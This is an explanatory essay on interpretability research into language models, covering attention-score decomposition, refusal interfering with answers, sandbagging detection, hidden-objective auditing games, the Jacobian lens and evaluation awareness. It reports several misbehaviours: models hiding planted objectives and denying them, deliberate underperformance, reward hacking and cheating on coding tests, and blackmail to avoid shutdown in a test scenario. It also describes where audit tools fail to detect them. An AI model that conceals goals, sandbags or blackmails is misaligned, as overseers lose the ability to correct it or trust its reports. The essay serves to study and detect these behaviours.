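When attention heads share a computation, the behaviour of a single head can be misleading. Suppose a model should predict 4 after the token 1, but only if 0 appeared earlier. One head always pushes towards 4 when it reads 1. A second head cancels this by writing the exact opposite, unless 0 appeared earlier, in which case it attends to 0 and writes nothing. Anyone who studied only the first head would conclude that the model always predicts 4 after 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) offered a toy model of this kind as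 an example of attention superposition. *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains that, after working out the algorithm, the researchers were no longer sure the term fitted.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found stronger evidence in a real language model. In *Progress on Attention*, they trained dictionaries on an 18-layer transformer and let each feature use any combination of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. A dictionary that covered the heads of two layers needed only about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries, so some features probably extend across layers.

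These dictionaries describe what information the heads move, but none of them explains why a head attends where it does. They either take the attention pattern from the model or ignore it. Jermyn and colleagues point out that this omits the most interesting part of how a model answers a multiple-choice question, because it answers by attending to one of the options.

### Splitting the score into pairs of features

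Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting the attention score itself. They used sparse autoencoders to write each residual-stream vector as a sum of features. Let the current token have features with directions dⱼ and strengths fⱼ, and let the token it may attend to have features with directions dₘ and strengths gₘ. The score is a dot product of two such sums, so it can be multiplied out:

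s = sum over all pairs (j, m) of fⱼ · gₘ · wⱼₘ + (terms for the offsets and errors),

where wⱼₘ = (Qdⱼ) · (Kdₘ).

The strengths depend on the text, while wⱼₘ depends only on the head's weights and the dictionary. The pair raises the score when wⱼₘ is positive and lowers it when wⱼₘ is negative.

One of Kamath's examples is a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". Haiku continues with "Sue", using heads that attend from the second "Mary" back to "Sue". Suppose that the second "Mary" has a "Mary" feature of strength 2 and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature of strength 1. At "Sue", a "token after Mary" feature has strength 1.5 and the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature has strength 2. If w is 1 for the two matching pairs and 0 for the two mismatched ones, the score is

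2 × 1.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 × 1 = 3 + 2 = 5.

The head therefore attends to "Sue" for two independent reasons. If the current token lost the aunt-or-uncle feature, the score would fall to 3, and the head might still attend to "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found both interactions, along with several others, and the mismatched pairs contributed little.

The researchers also used the method on an ordinary multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. A "correct answer" feature was active on the tokens of the right option. It interacted with a feature at the end of the prompt that represents the need to give a multiple-choice answer, and the resulting high score made certain heads attend to the right option. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature on that option and strengthened it on another, Haiku's answer changed accordingly. They could not fully trace how the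 model computes this feature, because much of its input came from parts of the activations that the dictionary does not explain.

The method explains a token's score rather than its weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A low weight may mean that something lowered the token's score or that another token's score rose. The calculation includes negative contributions, but researchers still have to find the important ones by hand. When researchers intervene on some heads, others may also compensate. In a similar test with "Aunt Sally", Kamath's team had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of heads, but needed fewer than half as many when it kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed.

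Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, started from the same expansion but looked for general rules instead of explaining single prompts. Working on GPT-2 small, they used three kinds of rule to describe what activates a head's output features. A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one token follows another at any distance, such as "then" after "If". An absence rule keeps a feature off when a distracting token is present. For example, one feature is active on the "com" of a web address unless "twitter" appears, because "twitter" draws the head's attention away. A counting rule depends on how often something occurs.

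Absence rules are easy to miss because researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, and those texts rarely contain the distractor. Skip-gram rules worked fairly well in the early layers and worse in the later ones. The approach is still new, and researchers are also trying other ways to split the score. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) look for the few dimensions that control a head's attention.

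### Three explanations for Haiku's errors

Goel and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop from 100% to 48.1%:

- Wrong belief: the statement of harmful intent makes the model represent the wrong option as the correct one.
- Late flip: the heads that select answers still attend to the right option, but a later step reverses the choice.
- Blocked selection: features related to refusal prevent those heads from attending to the right option.

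To test whether the model held a wrong belief, they summed the "correct answer" feature's activation over the tokens of each option. The statement of harmful intent lowered the total for the right option, but that total still exceeded the wrong option's in 93% of cases. So the model usually still represented the right answer as correct. This conclusion depends on the feature's label being accurate, which Kamath's earlier experiment supports. The other 7% of cases remain unexplained, and the model may have held a wrong belief in them.

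A late reversal of the answer by the final MLP would leave the attention patterns unchanged. But the answer-selecting heads, which attended mainly to the right option without the harmful statement, attended about equally to both options when it was added, and often slightly more to the wrong one. The fault therefore occurs while the heads are selecting an answer, or earlier, and such a reversal is not needed to explain it.

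To find out what was interfering, the team split the heads' scores into contributions from pairs of features. The "correct answer" feature still raised the score, but a second pair lowered it: a harm-detection feature on the tokens being read and a "refuse and redirect" feature at the position attending to them. In ordinary conversations, "refuse and redirect" is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

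An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the choice. Suppose the "answer needed" feature always has strength 2, and "refuse and redirect" has strength 2 when the user states a harmful aim and 0 otherwise. "Answer needed" interacts with "correct answer" with w = 1, "refuse and redirect" interacts with harm detection with w = −1, and the other pairs have no effect.

| Option | Harmful aim stated? | "Correct answer" strength | Harm-detection strength | Score | Weight |
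|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No | 2 | 0 | 4 | 95% |
| Wrong | No | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| Right | Yes | 1.5 | 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 27% |
| Wrong | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 73% |

This works only if the harm-detection feature is stronger on the right option. If it had strength 2 on both options, the scores would be −1 and −3, and the right option would still get 88% of the weight, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

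### How strong the evidence is

Interventions provide the best evidence for blocked selection. When Goel and colleagues suppressed "refuse and redirect", accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%, and the heads' attention shifted back towards the right options. Suppressing the feature only where it enters the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. The feature therefore causes most of the errors by changing where heads attend. A follow-up could check whether the 7% of questions that stayed wrong are the same 7% on which the "correct answer" feature favoured the wrong option.

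The evidence about which features it interacts with is weaker. The team compared each pair's interaction with those of 1,000 random pairs in a typical answer-selecting head. The interaction between harm detection and "refuse and redirect" was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean, while the one between "correct answer" and "refuse and redirect" was negligible. If the interactions are normally distributed, about one pair in 3,000 is that far below the mean. But a dictionary of 10,000 features forms 100 million pairs, so tens of thousands would be as extreme.

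Strengthening the harm-detection feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, as the account predicts. Weakening it on the right option should also have helped, but did not do so consistently. The team suggests that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers, so weakening one feature is not enough. "Refuse and redirect" also interacts with the part of the activations that the dictionary leaves unexplained, so some of the mechanism may be missing.

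Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. They concern one model and one small set of questions. The researchers found similar interactions when users asked for a diagnosis based on medical symptoms or for help with a fake invoice, but studied these cases in less depth. The base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, got 100% right even with the harmful statements. Later training must have produced the behaviour, but it may have built the mechanism from scratch or adapted something the base model already had.

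### What each level of access could have shown

| Access | Is the right answer represented? | Do the heads select it? | What interferes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream alone | Yes, with a reliable probe | Only indirectly | Can implicate refusal, but not the route |
| Attention patterns alone | No | Yes | No |
| Features combined with heads | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

With access to only the residual stream, a researcher could have trained a probe for correctness on the tokens of each option and found evidence that the model did not believe its wrong answer. Reading the stream at the last token, layer by layer, might have shown a switch to a wrong letter in the late layers, if the right letter had been ahead in the middle layers. If the right letter never got ahead, the researcher would still not know which heads had failed. Removing the refusal direction might have restored the right answers,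 which would have suggested that refusal was involved, but it wouldn't have shown that refusal acts on attention.

Attention patterns alone could have ruled out a late flip, but they can't distinguish a wrong belief from blocked selection. Heads that attend to whichever option the model represents as correct would also attend to the wrong option if the model represented it as correct. The "correct answer" feature distinguishes the two explanations, and the feature pairs then suggest a cause. A list of active features without the heads would have included both "correct answer" and "refuse and redirect" but left their connection unclear, especially since the two hardly interact directly.

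### Lacking knowledge and withholding it

Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model has dangerous knowledge but performs badly on the tests, they may release it with too few safeguards. Concealing capabilities in this way is called sandbagging.

Haiku's score of 48.1% looks like ignorance, since random guessing on 129 two-option questions would score between about 41% and 59% in 95% of attempts. A model that identified every right answer and deliberately avoided it would score close to zero, so the result looks more like interference than a consistent strategy. This inference is tentative because a model could also hide what it knows by answering at random.

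In this experiment, the model answered the same questions perfectly without the harmful statements, so researchers could tell that it had the knowledge without looking inside it. They can't make that comparison when the question itself is dangerous, because removing the danger would change the question. A "correct answer" feature that stayed active on the right option would then be useful evidence that the model was withholding the answer, but Goel and colleagues did not test the feature on such questions.

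Reading the model's replies may not help either. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of using another model to grade 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs such as refusal and deliberate inaccuracy. Such a grader can catch a model that writes about holding back, but when the reply is only "A", it can't tell whether the model withheld the right answer or didn't know it.

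*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless a password was present. A second team tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, it classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three normal models. The underperforming models had learned to imitate a weaker model, which made their mistakes look natural. Probes correctly flagged one model but also produced false alarms.

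Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was withholding anything. Even with access to this method, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they already knew which models were which.

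Changes in attention heads can reveal that a model is underperforming without explaining it. For *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 400 questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They linked heads whose outputs varied together across questions and sorted them into groups. When models had an incentive to answer wrongly, heads had fewer links within their groups in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. The smallest drop was 0.31 percentage points, not far above the 0.24 points that was the largest change from rewording the instructions to answer correctly.

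Switching off the heads that lost the most links recovered some of the hidden performance, more than switching off random heads did on average, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. This identifies heads that contribute to the underperformance, but not the features that redirected them. It therefore leaves open whether the model is following an instruction to fail or its refusal features are interfering with its answers.

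Answer selection can also interfere with refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Both models almost never refused in the multiple-choice format, even on questions they had refused when given no answer options. Their accuracy on those questions was about the same as on the rest.

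Switching off the ten heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters raised the probability of a word that usually begins a refusal from under 1% to about 5%, and lowered the probability of the right letter from 77% to about 65%. In Qwen, refusal did not return. So in Llama, answer selection seems to suppress refusal, whereas in Haiku refusal disrupts answer selection. This difference may arise because the WMDP questions don't state a harmful aim, but the models also differ, and no one has run both experiments on the same model. A low multiple-choice score can therefore underestimate what a model knows, and a high one doesn't show that it would give the same information when asked openly.

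## Concealed objectives and awareness of being tested

Goel's team could diagnose Haiku's wrong answers partly because it knew which answers were wrong. An auditor who suspects a concealed objective doesn't know which of the model's replies are wrong, and each may look reasonable by itself. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues planted an objective in a model and asked four teams that knew nothing about it to investigate.

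### A model trained to exploit its graders

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores replies in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, and a model in training can raise its score by exploiting them. Marks's team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 such biases, including preferences for recipes that contain chocolate and for replies that recommend bottled water. Further training taught the model to exploit most of them and to deny doing so. The model also exploited biases left out of this further training, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models rather than just a set of habits.

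Four teams had three days to find the model's concealed objective. The three teams that could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its activations with a sparse autoencoder all found it. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

The fourth team lacked the training data as well as access to the model's internals, so this comparison doesn't show that access to internals made the difference. The training data included the documents about the biases, so anyone who searched it for the right words would find the objective stated almost outright. SAE features offered a way to find those words. In follow-up work by researchers who already knew the answer, some features that were active as the model began a reply turned out to represent text about reward-model biases. But researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it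 most strongly, and here those were probably the planted documents. The features may therefore have worked partly as a way to search the training data.

Talking to the model was also more useful than the fourth team's failure suggests. The model denied its objective when it replied as the assistant, but it revealed more when researchers made it write the user's next message. Its training to hide the objective had covered only the assistant's replies.

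Later work on the same model separated the value of access to internals from that of access to training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation h in ordinary text and another to turn the text back into an activation ĥ. The two models learn together to minimise the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Automated auditors that could read these descriptions found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than auditors with other tools. They could do so without the training data, so access to internals can be enough. But the descriptions contain some false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, they might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely more on themes that recur across neighbouring tokens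 than on single statements.

### Audits with and without access to internals

Comparing auditing tools requires more than one model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour was taught in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and two methods were used to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

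With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three tools that don't read the model's internals raised this rate. The most effective tool overall, at 58.0%, used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the chat format. Generating the user's messages in a similar way gave 53.2%, and forcing the model's replies to begin with chosen words gave 51.6%.

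The effect of five other tools depended on how the model had been trained. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs in particular gave little benefit on any type of model.

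SAEs did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts by conversation and in eight with SAE features, which pointed it towards AI policy. But it found the behaviour in 15 attempts with each of two tools that don't use internals, forced openings and plain-text continuation. Another behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and no internal tool helped the investigator find it. When the investigator had the model generate users' messages, many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

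Some of the failures came from the investigator rather than the tools. On a model that cheats at programming tests, the SAE tool found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about code. The ranking of the tools therefore reflects how well a fairly small model used them. The SAE tool also read only one layer, on 50 generic prompts, so a skilled human might have learned more with it.

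Auditing a model through conversation works best when the model reveals something about its objective in what it says. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the success of an auditor without internal access had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the model stated its planted bias. *Pando* (2026) varied this deliberately, using models that explained their behaviour truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting did at least as well as every method that used internals. When they were missing or misleading, gradient-based attribution had the advantage. This method estimates what contributed to an output from how sensitive the output is to small changes. Simple tools such as prompting may therefore do worse on a model that conceals its objective better than these test models did.

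### How the Jacobian lens works

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, and someone then has to interpret its features. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which describes an activation with words from the model's vocabulary.

Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ and token t. A change to this vector passes through the later layers and alters the final-layer vectors at that token and every later one. For small changes the relationship is roughly linear, so a table of slopes, called the Jacobian, can describe it. The entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final vector per unit change in coordinate j of the earlier one.

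The Jacobian differs from text to text and from token to token, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each:

J(ℓ) = average over texts, tokens t and tokens t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation h from layer ℓ, one computes

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h)).

Multiplying by J(ℓ) translates the activation into the form that the final layer uses. The function norm rescales the result as the model does, and W, the model's output matrix, turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The researcher then reads the highest-ranked words, which are those that such an activation tends to make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

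An older method, the logit lens, skips the translation and applies W directly. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, which in the final layer are the scores for "fake" and "recipe", in that order. A middle layer stores them in the reverse order, so J swaps them. For the middle-layer activation (1, 3), the logit lens gives "recipe" the higher score, 3 against 1. The J-lens first turns the activation into (3, 1) and, leaving out the rescaling, gives "fake" a probability of 88%.

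Averaging separates what a direction generally means from how the model uses it in one text. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to complete a sentence about how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Before it can answer "8", it has to work out that the animal is a spider. Suppose the direction for "spider" raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of 100 texts, including this one, and raises the score of "8" by 3 in this text only. The Jacobian for this text alone would label the direction "8". Averaged over all 100 texts, the direction raises "spider" by 1 and "8" by only 0.03, so the J-lens labels it "spider".

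The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions. The lens therefore often finds directions that the model uses.

Averaging can also hide a direction, as it hides opposed neurons in a voxel. If a direction raises the score of "secret" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, its average effect is zero. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and Liu, 2026) shows that the method favours directions whose effects are coherent, meaning roughly that later layers carry them forward consistently. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages within each cluster. This could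 recover the "secret" direction if the two kinds of context fell into different clusters.

### Words that accompany a planted objective

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model from Marks's auditing game. They used prompts unrelated to the planted biases ("What is 17 times 23?"), prompts that invite a biased reply (a request for a banana bread recipe) and questions about the model itself. At the start of the reply, "reward" and "bias" ranked among the top 25 tokens on all three kinds of prompt, most often on those that invited a biased reply. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective. The logit lens, applied to the same activations, also showed neither word.

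Both lenses read the residual stream at the same layers and tokens. Only the J-lens found the words, because it used better directions, not a finer recording. The researchers already knew which words to count, which made this easier than a blind audit. An auditor would have had to recognise that "reward" and "bias" mattered in a list that also contained "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

The researchers also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It learned first from documents about ways to cheat and then through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, after which its misbehaviour spread beyond cheating. Later safety training made it behave well in ordinary chat but not in longer coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I" and counted words such as "secretly", "trick", "fraud" and "fake" among the top ten tokens. These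 words were common in the cheating model and almost absent from a comparison model. In one case, they appeared when the user had only asked for a function to check credit-card numbers.

These words were already common after the model was trained on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal, and safety training weakened it without removing it. "Secretly" in a readout is therefore a reason to investigate the model, but it doesn't establish that the model is cheating in that reply. The lens showed no signal at any stage on prompts unrelated to coding.

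Both models had learned from documents that discuss their misbehaviour, which probably makes them easy cases for a method that looks for words. A model that learned to exploit its graders through trial and error alone might have no such words associated with the behaviour.

### Removing the signs of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only because it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues studied this with a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in this scenario.

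As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers ablated the directions for 28 tokens associated with artificial situations, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation.

| Outcome in 180 runs | Normal model | Test-related directions ablated |
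|---|---|---|
| Reasoning says that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 | 13 (7%) |

The ablation exposed blackmail attempts that the normal model never made in 180 runs. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, so it doesn't show that the normal model would never attempt blackmail. Even after the ablation, Sonnet 4.5 made no blackmail attempt in 93% of runs and usually reasoned that blackmail is wrong, so awareness of the test explains only part of its good behaviour.

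The ablation may have removed more than awareness of being tested. The 28 tokens included fragments of "false" and "hypothetical", so the model may also have become less able to doubt what it read. A useful control would be to ablate equally active directions unrelated to tests and check whether blackmail still appears.

### Measuring awareness that a model doesn't mention

Most developers measure a model's awareness of testing by counting how often its written reasoning mentions being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that show how misleading this count can be. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility unprompted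 fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Written reasoning, the coarsest record of a model's thinking, is also becoming less complete. AISI reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

Reading activations could help detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that Anthropic's natural language autoencoders indicated such recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. Gurnee and colleagues built a simpler measure from the J-lens. They took the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for a hundred unrelated words. When they rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, this score fell on all 11 sets of tests, and the fall was statistically significant on eight.

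The J-lens score also agrees fairly well with the autoencoders. In transcripts of automated audits of Opus 4.6, the autoencoders flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing awareness of being tested that the model did not mention. A randomly chosen flagged position had a higher J-lens score than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. That would be far too weak for an automatic alarm. A threshold that caught 80% of the flagged positions and a quarter of the rest would produce about 158 correct alarms and more than 23,000 false ones. The agreement also doesn't show that either method is right, since nobody knows at which positions the model recognised a test.

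Donnelly and colleagues built a model that provides this missing answer key. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to keep both the symbol and any talk of testing out of its reasoning. When told that it belonged to this family, the model used the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and in 14.8% of a collection of real user chats.

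The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They tested ten probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readouts, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation. They built all these tools on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. None predicted the symbol reliably, and they didn't consistently beat chance.

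This is a serious negative result, but it may not carry over to safety tests. The symbol mostly appears on exam-style questions. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the original Qwen's reasoning included a statement that it was probably being tested in 14% of cases, but the trained model used the symbol in only 5%. The trained model's rate rose to 94.3% when the system prompt said that the interaction was an evaluation. The symbol may therefore miss some of the suspicion that matters most in safety tests. The model had also changed since the researchers built the tools. Even so, anyone who wants to use such a tool as a detector now has to show that it works on cases where the right answer is known.

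### What neither a lens nor a dictionary would show

The J-lens has one direction for each token, so it has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write. In the email scenario, "blackmail" showed up only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this by averaging activations from passages that end just before a given word or phrase would appear. But an auditor would have to choose the phrases in advance and may not know which ones to choose.

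A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Hide", "error" and "user" could appear because the model is hiding an error from the user, or because it has noticed that the user is hiding one. In one transcript Opus 4.6 answered 42 when asked for an odd number, after reading that even numbers would earn a reward. An automated auditor with the J-lens saw "reward" and "contestant" but couldn't tell whether the model suspected a test. It scored 4.5 out of 10 on questions about this transcript, while an auditor with natural language autoencoders scored 10. (The autoencoders had also supplied the reference answers, which gave that auditor an advantage.)

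In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether these layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or hold such content in a form the averaged Jacobian can't translate.

In the layers where the lens works, about 25 of its directions are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. But variance is a poor guide to importance here, as it was in the small network that computed an easy and a hard property. The researchers split the representation of a concept into the part that the lens can read and the rest. The readable part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, yet replacing it brought the substitute concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

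Routine processing depends much less on what the lens reads. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, the model broke lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens, though numbers did appear when someone asked for the line's length. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could become automatic in the same way if training reinforced it often enough.

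Suppose, for example, that a model has learned to favour one company's product. When it is about to recommend something, an attention head attends to the names of two equally suitable products, and its weights add 0.7 to the attention score of the favoured one. Softmax then gives that name 67% of the head's attention instead of 50%. The lens would show both names, with one ranked slightly higher, as it might in an honest model with a harmless preference, and an SAE would show features for the same two products. No activation has to represent the company's interests or the need for secrecy, because the preference is in the head's weights.

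Splitting the attention score into pairs of features, as Kamath and colleagues did, could expose the extra 0.7 if someone examined the right head. Counting the model's recommendations would be easier. If the model names the favoured product as often as the head attends to it, 100 requests should produce about 67 recommendations for it, more than three standard errors above the 50 expected without a preference. But counting would miss a preference that operated only in rare circumstances the auditor never thought to test.

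An auditor who uses both the lens and a dictionary will still miss a concept if the lens has no word for it and it falls in the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves unexplained. Nobody has shown that a real model conceals an objective in this way. The successful tests of the lens provide little evidence about how likely this is, because the researchers planted objectives that are easy to name.

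### What outside auditors can check

Developers can use every method described here on their own models. An outside auditor can use only those that the developer's access arrangements permit.

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | A chat window |
| Forced openings, generated user messages, plain-text continuation | Control over the exact text that the model receives |
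| Probes and SAE features | Activations, plus labelled examples or a trained dictionary |
| Jacobian lens | Activations, plus gradients through the model to compute the matrices |
| Natural language autoencoders | Activations, plus the compute to train two more language models |
| Search for documents that taught the behaviour | The training data |

Control over the exact text the model receives is probably the best kind of access for an auditor to request first. It gave the largest gains in *AuditBench* and doesn't require the developer to reveal any weights. Chat products generally don't offer it, because they add the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Auditors limited to these products can't make the model write the user's next message, which was one way to get past the concealment in Marks's model.

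The J-lens wouldn't require a developer to share weights either. Once someone has computed the matrices, a readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer, followed by the model's usual output step. The developer could do this on its own servers and return lists of words for the prompts, tokens and layers the auditor chooses. The auditor would still have to trust that the lists came from the model the public uses. The auditor could partly check this by requesting readouts on questions with a known intermediate step, such as the one about the spider, but a developer who wanted to mislead could pass this check and alter other readouts.

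Training data is harder to share because of its size and commercial value, and natural language autoencoders make it less essential than it was in Marks's game. But hypotheses drawn from activations alone are hard to confirm. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, the autoencoders suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. An outside auditor without the training data could have reported the suspicion but not traced the behavior to those examples.

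## Traits of a whole reply: single tokens against whole turns

An auditor with access to activations still has to decide how much text to read at once. Probes, the Jacobian lens and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually read the residual stream one token position at a time. If an SAE describes each token with 128 features, a 1,000-token reply produces 128,000 feature activations in a single layer. Anthropic reports that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of activations, and that many of the features concern syntax or wording. Traits such as flattery or sarcasm belong to a whole reply and may not show clearly at any single token.

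### Averaging a turn before training the dictionary

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, tried a simple remedy. A turn is one message from the user or the assistant. For a turn of n tokens with residual-stream vectors x₁ to xₙ, they computed the average

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n

and trained an SAE to reconstruct x̄ instead of the separate vectors. The average has as many coordinates as each vector, so the SAE's design didn't have to change. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a large collection of real chats and a dictionary of 32,768 features, of which about 128 are active per turn, however long the turn is.

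Averaging over a turn preserves whatever stays the same from token to token. Suppose each vector is the sum of a constant part, such as the topic, and a part specific to the token. If the token-specific parts are independent and average to zero, averaging n of them shrinks their typical size by a factor of √n. Turns in the training data had about 168 tokens on average, so the factor is about 13.

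An SAE trained on single tokens reconstructs turn averages much less accurately than one trained on those averages. Der and colleagues found that its squared error was 36% of the averages' squared length, compared with 10% for the SAE trained on averages. The SAE trained on averages did even worse on single tokens, with an error of 180%, which is higher than the 100% it would get by always returning zero.

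In one of their examples, the assistant answered 95 to the question "What is the highest number below 100 which does not contain 9?" The right answer is 88. The strongest per-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-level feature had the label "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles".

Der and colleagues picked this example by hand because it showed the contrast well. The label also doesn't establish that the feature detects errors. The other texts that activated it strongly were wrong answers to nearly the same puzzle, so a feature for the puzzle itself could have received the same label if chatbots usually get the puzzle wrong. A simple check would be to change the answer to 88 and see whether the feature stops activating.

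### Describing a turn and identifying it

The main comparison used 2,000 turns held out from SAE training. In one test, a judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) read a list of feature descriptions and had to pick the matching turn out of ten. In a second test, the judge compared two lists and chose the one that described the turn more completely. For this test, Claude had summarised each turn under 24 headings, such as topic, tone, persona and intended audience.

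Der and colleagues first had to combine per-token features into one list per turn. For each feature, they used either its highest activation or the sum of its activations across the turn.

| Features | Turn identified among ten | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Per-token, highest activation | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Per-token, summed | 87.0% | 60.2% |

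The turn-averaged list won 79.7% of comparisons against the per-token list based on highest activations, though Anthropic's shorter account of the work gives 77%. The figure depends heavily on the judge. When Der and colleagues made Sonnet begin its verdict with words they had supplied, the preference disappeared (50.6%). With a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, the turn-averaged list won 84.4% or 67.8% of comparisons, depending on whether they supplied the opening words. A measure that uses text similarity instead of a judge also ranked turn-averaged features first, but only narrowly, at 0.663 against 0.647 for summed per-token features.

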